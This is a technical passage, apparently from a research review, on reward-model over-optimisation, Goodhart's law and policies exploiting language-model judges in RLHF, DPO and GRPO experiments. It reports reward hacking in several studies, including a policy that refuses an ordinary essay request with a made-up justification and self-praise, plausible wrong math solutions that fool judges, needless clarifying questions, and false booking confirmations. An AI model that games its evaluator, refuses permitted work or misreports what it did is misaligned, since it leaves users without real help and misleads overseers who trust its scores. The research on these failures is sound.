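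For reinforcement learning, the slope of the curve is a − b·log d − b. The peak is where the slope is zero, so

d = exp(a/b − 1),

and substituting this into the formula gives a peak gain of b·exp(a/b − 1). The gain is back to zero when log d = a/b. That value of d is e times the value at the peak, so the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times as large, whatever a and b are.

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gain peaks at d = e, or 7.4 nats, and falls to zero by 55 nats.

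| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.7 | 1.36 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 1.23 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 0 |
| 100 | 10.0 | −1.51 |

The curve is fairly flat near the top. The policy keeps at least 90% of the maximum gain anywhere between 4 and 16 nats, so developers don't need to stop at exactly the right moment. But they can't tell from the proxy reward when they have passed the peak, because that reward keeps rising roughly in proportion to d.

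The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), with a gain of a²/(4b), and returns to zero when the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying several and keeping those that fit best, rather than deriving them from a theory. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it is probably wrong for very small changes. The best-of-n formula passed a stricter test. They chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it predicted results up to n = 60,000.

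KL divergences from PPO and best-of-n are not comparable. PPO needs far more KL to reach the same gain, and also to lose that gain through over-optimisation. A policy can change in ways that add to the divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward. The two methods look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, though PPO reached a higher peak gold reward.

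Developers who can collect some human ratings could estimate the curve for their own policy and judge. Dividing the formula by d gives gain/d = a − b·log d, which is a straight line in log d, so two measurements are enough to fit it. If the gain in people's ratings were 1.00 at 1 nat and 1.31 at 4 nats, a would be 1 and b would be 0.5, with the peak at 7.4 nats. If noise in the ratings lowered the second gain to 1.20, the predicted peak would be at 4.3 nats. An early forecast is therefore very rough, and developers would need to keep collecting ratings as training continues.

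### What moves the peak

Larger reward models can bear more optimisation. With PPO, a was about the same for reward models of all sizes, while b fell smoothly as size increased. Because the ratio a/b is in an exponent, small changes in b have large effects. In the worked example, reducing b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the gain at the peak from 1.36 to 1.79.

More preference data also raised the gold reward and reduced its later decline, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not improve the gold reward, while using 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on test data are equally robust, even if one is larger and the other had more training data.

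The researchers compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, expecting the larger one to exploit the proxy sooner. The larger policy started with better replies and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was almost the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

### The KL penalty as early stopping

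When Gao and colleagues added KL penalties of various strengths to PPO, policies trained with a penalty earned about the same gold reward at any given divergence as policies trained without one. A stronger penalty only made training settle at a lower divergence, so it affected the gold reward much as stopping early would. The penalised policies had higher proxy rewards at the same divergence, so the gap between proxy and gold rewards was wider.

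The researchers caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training. They also could not explain why PPO's built-in limit on each update seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that tuning β raised PPO's gold reward. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a well-chosen β can keep the policy near the peak when it would otherwise drift past it. Even with the best β, PPO did not match a method that also retrained the reward model as the policy changed. The retraining used no new labels, but gave more weight to the existing comparisons most relevant to the policy's current replies.

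If the penalty only slows optimisation, developers can get the same benefit by saving copies of the policy during training and choosing the one that people rate highest. The penalty is still convenient because it works without ratings, but developers have to choose β, and the right value depends on where human ratings peak.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Gao and colleagues explain the fall in gold reward using a classification from *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which distinguishes four ways that optimising a measure can weaken its connection with the goal.

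Choosing replies with high scores also selects for errors in the scores, an effect called regressional Goodhart. Suppose a policy writes eight equally good booking confirmations and the judge's scores vary a little at random. The reply with the top score got it by luck, and that score overstates how satisfied the user would be.

**Extremal.** A relationship that holds among ordinary replies may break down among extreme ones. If clerks who give more detail have more satisfied customers, a reward model learns to favour detail. Training then produces replies that are longer than any clerk would write, repeat the dates three times and list the whole breakfast menu. Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The reward model may have learned a simplified relationship that was accurate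 only in the middle of the range, or the true relationship may change beyond a certain point.

Checking a reward model on ordinary replies can easily miss this problem. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible replies. Two make up 98% of what the model writes, and the reward ranks them correctly. The third is the least acceptable but has the highest reward. Across the model's usual output, the reward is positively correlated with acceptability, yet optimisation shifts probability to the third reply.

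A **causal** failure can occur when a feature goes with satisfaction without causing it. Users like a reference number because it normally means the clerk has booked a room. A policy that invents a number gets the higher score without making the booking, as in the false confirmation. Apologies could work the same way. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. If clerks who apologise also tend to fix the problem, apologies will go with satisfaction in the data, but adding "sorry" to the repeated question doesn't fix the problem.

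In the **adversarial** case, someone with a different goal manipulates the measure. A hotel that knew about the judge could fill its database entry with phrases that raise the judge's scores for replies that quote them. Gao and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a policy that actively manipulates the reward model. They considered their models too weak to do this and warned that their scaling laws might break down for more capable ones. Developers now train policies far more capable than GPT-3, so this warning deserves more weight than it did in 2022.

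*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* criticises this classification, arguing that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful and that the regressional form doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second point is a good one. Goodhart's 1975 remark, quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019), was that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control, whereas in the regressional form high scores are too optimistic but still correlate with better replies.

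### Why noise alone predicts no decline

Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus an independent error, and both have normal distributions. Among replies with a particular proxy reward,

expected gold = average gold + (proxy − average proxy) × Var(gold) / [Var(gold) + Var(error)].

The final fraction is the slope from regressing the gold reward on the proxy reward, which is their covariance divided by the variance of the proxy. Since the error is independent of the gold reward, the covariance is Var(gold) and the variance of the proxy is Var(gold) + Var(error).

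Suppose true satisfaction averages 3 with a variance of 0.25, and the judge's errors average zero with a variance of 0.5. True satisfaction then accounts for one third of the variance in the judge's scores. Replies that the judge scores at 4.5 have an expected satisfaction of 3.5, and those it scores at 4.8 have an expected satisfaction of 3.6. Two thirds of the apparent improvement is noise, but a higher score always means a better reply on average. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes's rule can correct the overestimate.

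The KL-penalised optimum leads to the same conclusion. It multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(proxy/β), which equals exp(gold/β) × exp(error/β). If the error is independent of the gold reward, the second factor favours good and bad replies equally. The policy therefore has the same average gold reward as it would under a perfect judge with the same β, although it moves further from the reference model. Weakening the penalty still raises the gold reward.

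The regressional form of Goodhart's law alone does not explain the fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues observed. They attribute the fall mainly to the extremal form, which they associate with the *b* term. They interpret the amount by which *a* is below the slope of the proxy reward as the regressional part.

Very large errors are another possible cause. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values, though rare, are much more common than under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can get an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model. It only needs to write wildly overrated replies a tiny fraction of the time. The average proxy reward becomes very high, while the gold reward is no better than at the start. *On Goodhart's law, with an application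 to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) similarly finds that the tail of the error determines whether over-optimising a measure is useless or harmful.

Kwa and colleagues checked two real reward models and found mostly light tails. They also searched for strings of tokens that one of the models overrated. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 points of reward. A satisfaction score can't be heavy-tailed, since it never exceeds 5.

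This leaves errors that depend on the quality of the reply, and Kwa and colleagues think these explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Such errors can cause a decline without favouring bad replies on average. In a variation on one of their examples, true quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge is exactly right about replies more than one standard deviation from the mean. For the others, its errors average zero but have a standard deviation of 2. This could describe a judge that scores perfect bookings and obvious blunders correctly but is erratic about everything in between.

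| Replies kept | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| All | 0 |
| Score of at least 0 | 0.56 |
| Score of at least 1 | 0.74 |
| Score of at least 2 | 0.57 |
| Score of at least 4 | 0.32 |

Selecting replies more strictly by the judge's score improves their quality at first and then lowers it, because nearly all the highest scores go to mediocre replies that the judge overrated by chance. A developer who checked the judge for bias at each level of quality would find none.

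*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls over-optimisation a "structural guarantee" when developers optimise a simplified objective. This seems too strong. A growing gap between proxy and gold rewards is hard to avoid, but whether the gold reward falls depends on the kind of errors the proxy makes.

### The same curve in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still over-optimise. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons between summaries. They used DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, and ran each with seven values of β. The gold reward was the share of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

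With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with weak constraints often did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. DPO and SLiC showed a similar pattern on Anthropic's assistant conversations, which are closer to dialogue than summaries are.

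The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fit these win rates. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But the best-of-n formula, a quadratic curve in d, fit about as well, so the data don't show which of the two is right.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the preference data constrain the policy. Suppose there are three possible replies to a user: the completed booking, the chatty booking and the false confirmation. The data compare the completed and chatty bookings twice, and each wins once. If the reference model gives these two equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the policy does too. A policy can meet this condition by giving each of them a probability of 50%, or by giving each 0.1% and the false confirmation 99.8%, since the data don't compare that reply with anything. Real data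 cover only a tiny share of possible replies, so there are many such gaps.

The usual training statistics were little help in predicting the decline. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of a model's implied rewards in predicting preferences had little or no correlation with the quality of its summaries. Correcting for length changed the shape of the curve but didn't remove the decline.

### How much improvement the preference data can support

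Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how a and b depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a reward model has learned from M comparisons and the policy may move K nats from the reference model, the greatest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The argument uses a simplified model. There is a large set of possible replies, and each has an independent gold reward from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Only a fraction p of the replies are relevant to any given prompt. The initial policy chooses among the relevant ones without knowing anything about their rewards. Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy trained on the comparisons can gain more than

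σ√(2 × min[K, log(1 + 2pM)])

on average. The proof has two parts, one for each limit.

The KL limit comes from a standard inequality that bounds how far a change of distribution can move an average. For any positive t, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The data limit comes from counting replies. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different replies, and if a fraction p of them are relevant to a typical prompt, that leaves about 2pM. The data contain no information about any other replies, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of those 2pM. The best of m independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean.

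The bound is also nearly achievable. Comparing every pair among √(2M) replies takes about M comparisons and ranks them all. When M and K are large, choosing the highest-ranked relevant reply comes within a factor of about √2 of the bound.

Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the limit on the gain only slowly. If p is 0.01, 600 comparisons can support a gain of at most 2.3σ, while 500 times as many (300,000) can support at most 4.2σ, which is less than double.

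The result suggests setting the KL budget K to about log(pM). A smaller budget makes the policy miss improvements that the data could support, while a larger one leaves room to over-optimise. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies raising the budget by only about 0.7 nats. Developers can't calculate the budget directly because they don't know p, a simplified measure of how well preferences about one prompt carry over to another. The rule is more useful for adjusting a budget that has already worked. Even then, PPO uses KL less efficiently than the methods in the study, so its budget would need to be larger.

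The formula levels off and never falls because it describes the best possible use of the data. An ideal reward model would give an average score to every reply the data gave no information about, so optimisation would not push the policy towards those replies. A real reward model scores some of these replies too high.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and selected replies by best-of-n, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for taking the square root is weak for that proxy, though it is stronger for the two larger ones. √log M still fit well when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

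The experiment added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the benefit of more data may have come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. The study didn't use human labels or train any policies. It approximated the KL-penalised optimum by reweighting sampled replies instead of running PPO, and this reweighting gave similar results to best-of-n.

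*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a related argument to reach a more alarming conclusion about very capable agents that pursue a fixed objective defined by outcomes. Under its assumptions, making such an objective safe would take an impractically large amount of information about people's preferences. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still gives valuable results, much as stopping near the peak does here. The theorem has less bearing on a judge that scores the wording of a single booking reply, because such a judge evaluates what the policy does directly rather than its results in the world.

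### Applying the laws to a satisfaction judge

A prompted judge has no obvious M. The ChatGPT judge that Hu and colleagues used had at most six example dialogues in its prompt, but it had already been trained on an enormous amount of text and on human preferences about other tasks, so no count of comparisons can measure how much information it has about hotel guests. It is also much larger than the proxies in these experiments, which might let it bear more optimisation. But the trend in b comes from reward models that were all trained on the same gold model's labels, and the trend may not extend to a judge that was never trained on the task.

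The experiments also used single instructions and summaries more than long conversations, so the values of a and b, and the position of the peak, could be quite different for booking conversations. Developers would have to find the peak by collecting human ratings at several points in training.

Using a model in place of people also hides some of the problem. A proxy and a gold model from the same family may share mistakes that people wouldn't make, so the measured decline could be too small. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their setup is that it leaves out how people's labels can differ from what people actually want. A gold model trained on those labels inherits the error. If raters believed false confirmations, the measured score could keep rising while more guests arrived to find they had no room.

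## What happens when the evaluator is a language-model judge

Most of the over-optimisation experiments described so far used a reward model that outputs only a number. A language-model judge can read written criteria, reason about a reply and explain its score, so it might be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this by training the same policies against judges that reason before scoring and judges that don't.

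### Judges that reason and judges that don't

As in the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, the researchers used a larger model in place of people. This gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It gave replies to written instructions a score from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller judges from the Qwen3 family on about 164,000 of these scores.

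The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning as well as its scores. They then had a round of reinforcement learning with the reward

reward = 1 − (predicted score − gold score)² / 81,

or −1 for an unusable answer. The second stage mainly fixed the format of their output. Before it, 5 to 10% of their answers were malformed, and afterwards fewer than 1% were.

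The judges' expected scores then served as rewards for training three policies: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. Training used GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, with eight replies to each instruction and no KL penalty by default. During training, the gold judge scored the policies' replies to 1,000 new instructions.

With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their gold scores peaked and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak, as larger reward models did for Gao and colleagues. But every policy had badly over-optimised by the end of training, even with the 14B judge.

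Liu and colleagues added a KL penalty with weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and the gold score still fell each time. They tested the penalty only with the 14B judge and the Llama policy, and the weights were fairly small.

Rubrics didn't prevent over-optimisation either, although they made the 14B judge more accurate. The gold judge wrote specific criteria for each instruction, and the 14B judge used them both in its own training and when scoring the policy.

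The results with reasoning judges looked much better. Policies trained against the 4B and 8B reasoning judges also approached the maximum training reward, but their gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. The 1.7B judge was the only reasoning judge whose policy's gold score still peaked and then fell, though the peak was higher and the decline milder than with its non-reasoning counterpart.

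### High scores for useless replies

Liu and colleagues then read the policies' replies. The Llama policy trained against the 4B reasoning judge had stopped doing what users asked. Given an ordinary request for an essay about habits, it refused, made up a justification, and filled the rest of its reply with assurances that it had responded well. All 100 replies the researchers inspected followed a similar pattern.

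The gold judge gave the essay refusal a 9. In its written reasoning, it accepted the made-up justification as genuine and concluded that refusing was correct. The researchers had seen replies written to manipulate the score in early experiments. They had rewritten the judge's prompt several times to tell it to look for such replies, but the gold judge still missed this one.

The replies also did well on *Arena-Hard-V2*, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each model's replies with those of a baseline model. In creative writing, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 and behind only OpenAI's o3. On the harder technical questions, it scored 39.1%. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared replies in pairs, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the technical questions. The other two policies did worse, and Liu and colleagues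 attribute this to differences between the base models.

Llama 3.1 8B is much weaker than gpt-oss-120b or GPT-4.1, but training gave it enough attempts to exploit their weaknesses by trial and error. With batches of 1,024 over 1,200 steps, the policy wrote at least 1.2 million replies. A type of manipulative reply that initially appeared once in 10,000 replies would have come up more than 100 times, and each high score would have made it more common.

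The rise in the gold score was therefore over-optimisation against the gold judge. The smaller judges had learned to reason as it did, so they probably learned to score the same things highly. Two further tests fit this explanation. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without the gold judge's reasoning to imitate, the policies' gold scores fell in the usual way. The decline was also worse when judges imitated shorter reasoning, averaging 43 tokens instead of 982.

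When the judge was Qwen3 4B, prompted to reason and score without further training, the policies' rewards rose rapidly but their gold scores improved very little. Of these tests, this is the closest to the method of Hu and colleagues, who prompted ChatGPT without training it on satisfaction labels, though ChatGPT is far more capable than Qwen3 4B.

No people rated the replies, so the experiment doesn't show when the policies stopped improving. Some of the slow early rise may have been real improvement. The instructions were mostly general requests rather than booking conversations. A booking policy with the same habit might tell the user that hotel rules forbid the reservation, and a judge that sees only the conversation couldn't check whether that was true.

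### Agreement on a test set

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 examples. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance),

multiplied here by 100. A score of 87.8 therefore means that the two judges disagreed 12.2% as much as they would have by chance. The table ranks some of the judges by agreement. "Imitation" means that the judge learned from the gold judge's written reasoning.

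| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, with imitation | 89.3 | Still high |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, no imitation | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, with imitation | 85.9 | Still high |
| 4B, reasoning, no imitation | 85.1 | Fell |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge is almost no guide to the quality of the policies it trains. The 14B non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge more than the 4B reasoning judge did, yet the gold judge scored its policies lower. Two of the reasoning judges had the same agreement, about 86, but opposite results. Lee and colleagues saw a milder version of this when reward models with quite different accuracy produced equally popular policies.

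As with the reward models discussed earlier, a test on ordinary replies can miss errors on the replies that training later makes common. If a type of reply makes up 1 in 10,000 of the test distribution, there is only a 7% chance that 738 examples include even one. Overrating such replies would change a judge's expected agreement by only 0.01 percentage points, but training against that judge would teach the policy to write nothing else.

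A developer could choose between ChatGPT and a trained judge by comparing their accuracy on MultiWOZ labels. High accuracy wouldn't show that a judge is safe to train against, although the comparison could rule out a judge that can't recognise bad replies at all.

### Wrong answers that look right

The gold judge's failure makes it hard to say how much the policies really improved. Mathematics problems avoid this because they have correct answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a collection of primary-school word problems. Both had first learned to imitate 2,000 worked solutions.

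Wang gave the judge a problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer, and asked whether the solution was right. The reward was based on the judge's probability of "Yes" compared with "No". Wang trained the policies with GRPO against eight judges, in 12 combinations, for 150 to 250 steps without a KL penalty, and tested them on 200 other problems.

The table shows some of the combinations. AUC, measured before training, is the probability that the judge scores a random correct solution higher than a random wrong one. The last column shows how much the judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions rose, as a share of the largest possible rise. For a judge that went from accepting 26.5% of wrong solutions to accepting 86%, this is (86 − 26.5)/(100 − 26.5), or 81%.

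| Policy | Judge | AUC | Solutions accepted, before and after | Solutions correct, before and after | Depth of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 99% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 82% |
| 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 67% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 37% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.68 | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% | 97% |
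| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.87 | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% | 41% |

Acceptance rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it. Accuracy, averaged over repeated runs, never rose by more than 4 percentage points, and it fell sharply with weaker judges.

These replies contained ordinary mistakes, unlike the bizarre replies in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. In one solution that the 7B judge accepted, the policy correctly found that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Wang classified the first error in 220 accepted solutions that the answer checker had marked as wrong. The first error was a wrong method in 127 solutions, an arithmetic slip in 54, and a misreading of the question in 28.

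Judges that were better at distinguishing correct from incorrect responses were exploited less. Across the 12 combinations, AUC and depth had a rank correlation of −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each model family, the larger judge also did better. Size was a poor predictor across families, since three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended at 37%, 67% and 85%.

This appears to conflict with the finding that agreement scores predict little, but the two experiments measured different things. Wang tested each judge on solutions written by the policy it was about to train, and the exploits were ordinary mistakes that those solutions already contained. Liu and colleagues tested their judges on other models' replies, and the decisive exploit was a strange one that appeared late. Testing a judge on the policy's own output is therefore probably worth doing, though it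 would miss exploits that the policy hasn't found yet.

To check whether accuracy had stayed flat only because these small policies couldn't learn much in 150 steps, Wang repeated the training with a reward that counted correct answers and left out the judge's score. The 1.5B policy's accuracy on 500 problems rose by 5.4 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 9.6, so its earlier lack of progress was due to the judge. The 0.5B policy gained only 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero, so the judges may have had little to do with its lack of progress.

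Wang tried to determine whether the speed of exploitation depends on the gap in ability between judge and policy or on the judge alone, but twelve combinations of judge and policy were too few to tell. Each combination had only two to four runs. The study also covers only one task, very small policies, and judges that answer in one word without reasoning.

### The same mistakes in other judges

An exploit would be less worrying if it worked only on the judge used in training, because a developer could detect it with a second judge. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this on GSM8K with a Qwen3 4B policy that acted as its own judge. The policy wrote several solutions to each problem, decided which were correct without seeing the answer, and trained on its own preferences with DPO. Zhou made it answer without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low.

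Over two rounds, the share of solutions the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct went from 21% to 20%. Zhou then showed solutions from before and after the first round to judges that had not been used in training.

| Judge | Wrong solutions accepted before | Wrong solutions accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59% | 83% |
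| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

Every judge, including those from other companies, accepted more wrong solutions than before. Even when three judges from different families all had to agree, they accepted more than half the wrong solutions, partly because their errors overlapped. But each judge accepted wrong solutions so often that, even if their errors had been independent, all three would still have accepted 0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92, or about 47%, of them.

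Zhou also trained a policy against all three judges at once. The share of its wrong solutions that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a Qwen3 14B judge not used in the training rose from 56% to 85%.

Exploits don't always transfer so well between judges. Wang took wrong solutions that had convinced Qwen judges and gave them to a Llama judge. Those that had convinced the weakest Qwen judge had almost no extra effect on the Llama judge, while those that had convinced the stronger ones partly worked. A policy can probably satisfy a weak judge with mistakes that only that judge overlooks, but needs more widely persuasive ones to satisfy a good judge. If so, a better training judge makes exploitation rarer but harder for a second judge to catch.

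Zhou explains the shared errors by arguing that a judge without the correct answer rates how plausible a solution looks. The 4B judge could solve 93% of the test problems itself, yet it accepted most of the wrong solutions it was shown. When told to recompute the answer before deciding, it still accepted 72% of them. When it had to write down its own answer before it could use the policy's, it accepted 1%. Reasoning therefore gave the judge little protection unless it reached its own conclusion independently.

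This remedy can help only when the judge can work out the answer. In the example of the full hotel it can't, because it sees only the conversation. For the technical part of *Arena-Hard-V2*, GPT-4.1 already has instructions to write its own answer first, and the second Llama policy still scored 86%.

### Tests in dialogue

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) report the most detailed test with conversations in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*. They trained a Qwen2.5 3B policy to write the next line of everyday conversations from *DailyDialog*, a collection of about 13,000 written dialogues. The judge was another copy of the same model. It compared each reply with the original line and gave it two scores from 0 to 1, one for similarity of meaning and one for completeness.

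This judge had an advantage over the one Hu and colleagues used, because it was given a good reply. The policy still exploited the judge by writing very long replies, reaffirming details that both speakers already knew, asking needless clarifying questions, repeating recent lines word for word, and offering several alternative replies in brackets. Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but the policy then found others.

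Long replies are an obvious way to score well with a judge that rates completeness, since a reply that mentions everything is unlikely to leave out what the person said. The needless questions are more worrying for booking systems. Hu and colleagues used a judge's feedback partly to remove this fault, but here feedback from a different judge encouraged it.

The judge's total score rose to about 1.4 out of 2, or 1.8 when the policy reasoned before replying. Two annotators also compared 100 replies from each model with the real replies, without knowing which was which, and chose the more natural and appropriate one each time.

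| Training | Average log-probability of the real reply | Win rate against the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −1.72 | 47.3% |
| Judge's score, no reasoning | −4.4 | No wins |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | No wins |

When the policy was allowed to reason, it did even worse on the first measure, although the judge scored it higher. In a separate experiment, Gandhi and colleagues rewarded the policy's reasoning only when it made the real reply more probable. That policy won 49.8% of comparisons, so reasoning itself wasn't the problem.

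The researchers checked their two judging criteria on 50 examples, and scores from Claude Opus 4.5 had correlations of more than 0.5 with human ratings on both. The 3B judge's scores had correlations of more than 0.5 with Claude's, so they trained with the 3B judge, which was cheaper. But correlations of this size don't guarantee that the 3B judge's scores correlate with human ratings, because two sets of scores can each have a correlation of 0.5 with a third and still be unrelated to each other.

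The tricks worked less well on Claude, which is another sign that stronger judges are harder to exploit. The judges in all these experiments are well behind the best models of late 2026, which may resist many of these particular tricks. But policies have also improved, and nobody in these studies trained a policy against Claude to see what else it would reward.

The aim of this experiment was to predict what people say, which is different from satisfying a user. A polite, thorough assistant might be good at its job without sounding like a person in *DailyDialog*. But the word-for-word repetition is still a fault, and annotators who never preferred the policy's replies probably didn't find them satisfying.

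A company developing a companion chatbot got a similar result with much larger models. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) first prompted leading language models to decide whether a person or a machine had written each reply, and rewarded the policy when the answer was "a person". The reward kept rising while the replies became strange. The researchers then trained their own judge. A version trained on single lines without the surrounding conversation rewarded replies that sounded human but didn't make sense in context. The paper gives no measurements of the decline, so it is weaker evidence than the *DailyDialog* study, but the chatbot is closer to a commercial product.

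Another design replaces the judge with a simulated user. In *RLVER* (2025), a language model plays someone with a problem and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 after each reply. The final score is the reward. Like the ratings of whole conversations described earlier, this score can reflect effects that appear only after several turns, but a false confirmation would probably still raise it.

### Gains that disappear and gains that never come

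These experiments show two different failures. In the curve that Gao and colleagues described, and in the results with non-reasoning judges, quality improved before it declined. In the mathematics experiments, the judge's approval rose while quality hardly improved at any stage. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, also separates the two and points out that an imperfect score doesn't always produce the same shape of curve. An exploit can be present from the start, or can raise the score without changing quality.

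In Wahi's own system, an automatic optimiser rewrote a model's instructions so that its explanations used vocabulary that a judge was more likely to pass. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23% to 80%, but the model was no more precise at finding defects, which was its actual task.

The difference matters because stopping early can save a gain that would otherwise disappear, but can't produce one that was never there. Which failure occurs depends partly on what the policy is able to do. Zhou's results fit a simple picture in which the policy can solve 20% of the problems and has no real chance with the other 80%. The judge accepts nearly all the correct solutions and, at first, 65% of the wrong ones, so it accepts

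0.20 + 0.80 × 0.65 = 0.72

of the total. Training can't make the policy solve the other problems. It can only make the wrong solutions more convincing, and once the judge accepts 91% of them, the total is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.91 = 0.93. The gap between acceptance and accuracy can never exceed the share of problems the policy gets wrong. When Zhou let a policy reason before answering, its accuracy started at 84%, and the gap was only 9 points.

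Something similar happened without any training when Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each coding problem and kept the one its judge rated highest. Of the chosen programs, 29% passed the tests, compared with 27% of programs picked at random, while the gap between the judge's verdicts and the test results grew from 20 points to 59.

Whether a policy exploits its judge also depends partly on chance. Zhou repeated the mathematics experiment five times with a Gemma 3 12B policy, changing only the random seed, and exploitation appeared in three of the five runs. One run without exploitation is therefore poor evidence that a judge is safe.

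Whether training produces a real gain can depend on how the system picks its replies. Wang measured accuracy on each policy's most likely answer. When the 1.5B policy instead picked its words at random according to their probabilities, 50 steps of training against the 3B Qwen judge raised its accuracy by 23 points. Training had mostly concentrated probability on answers that were already the most likely. A chatbot that samples its replies would benefit from this, but developers could get much the same benefit without training by always taking the most likely words.

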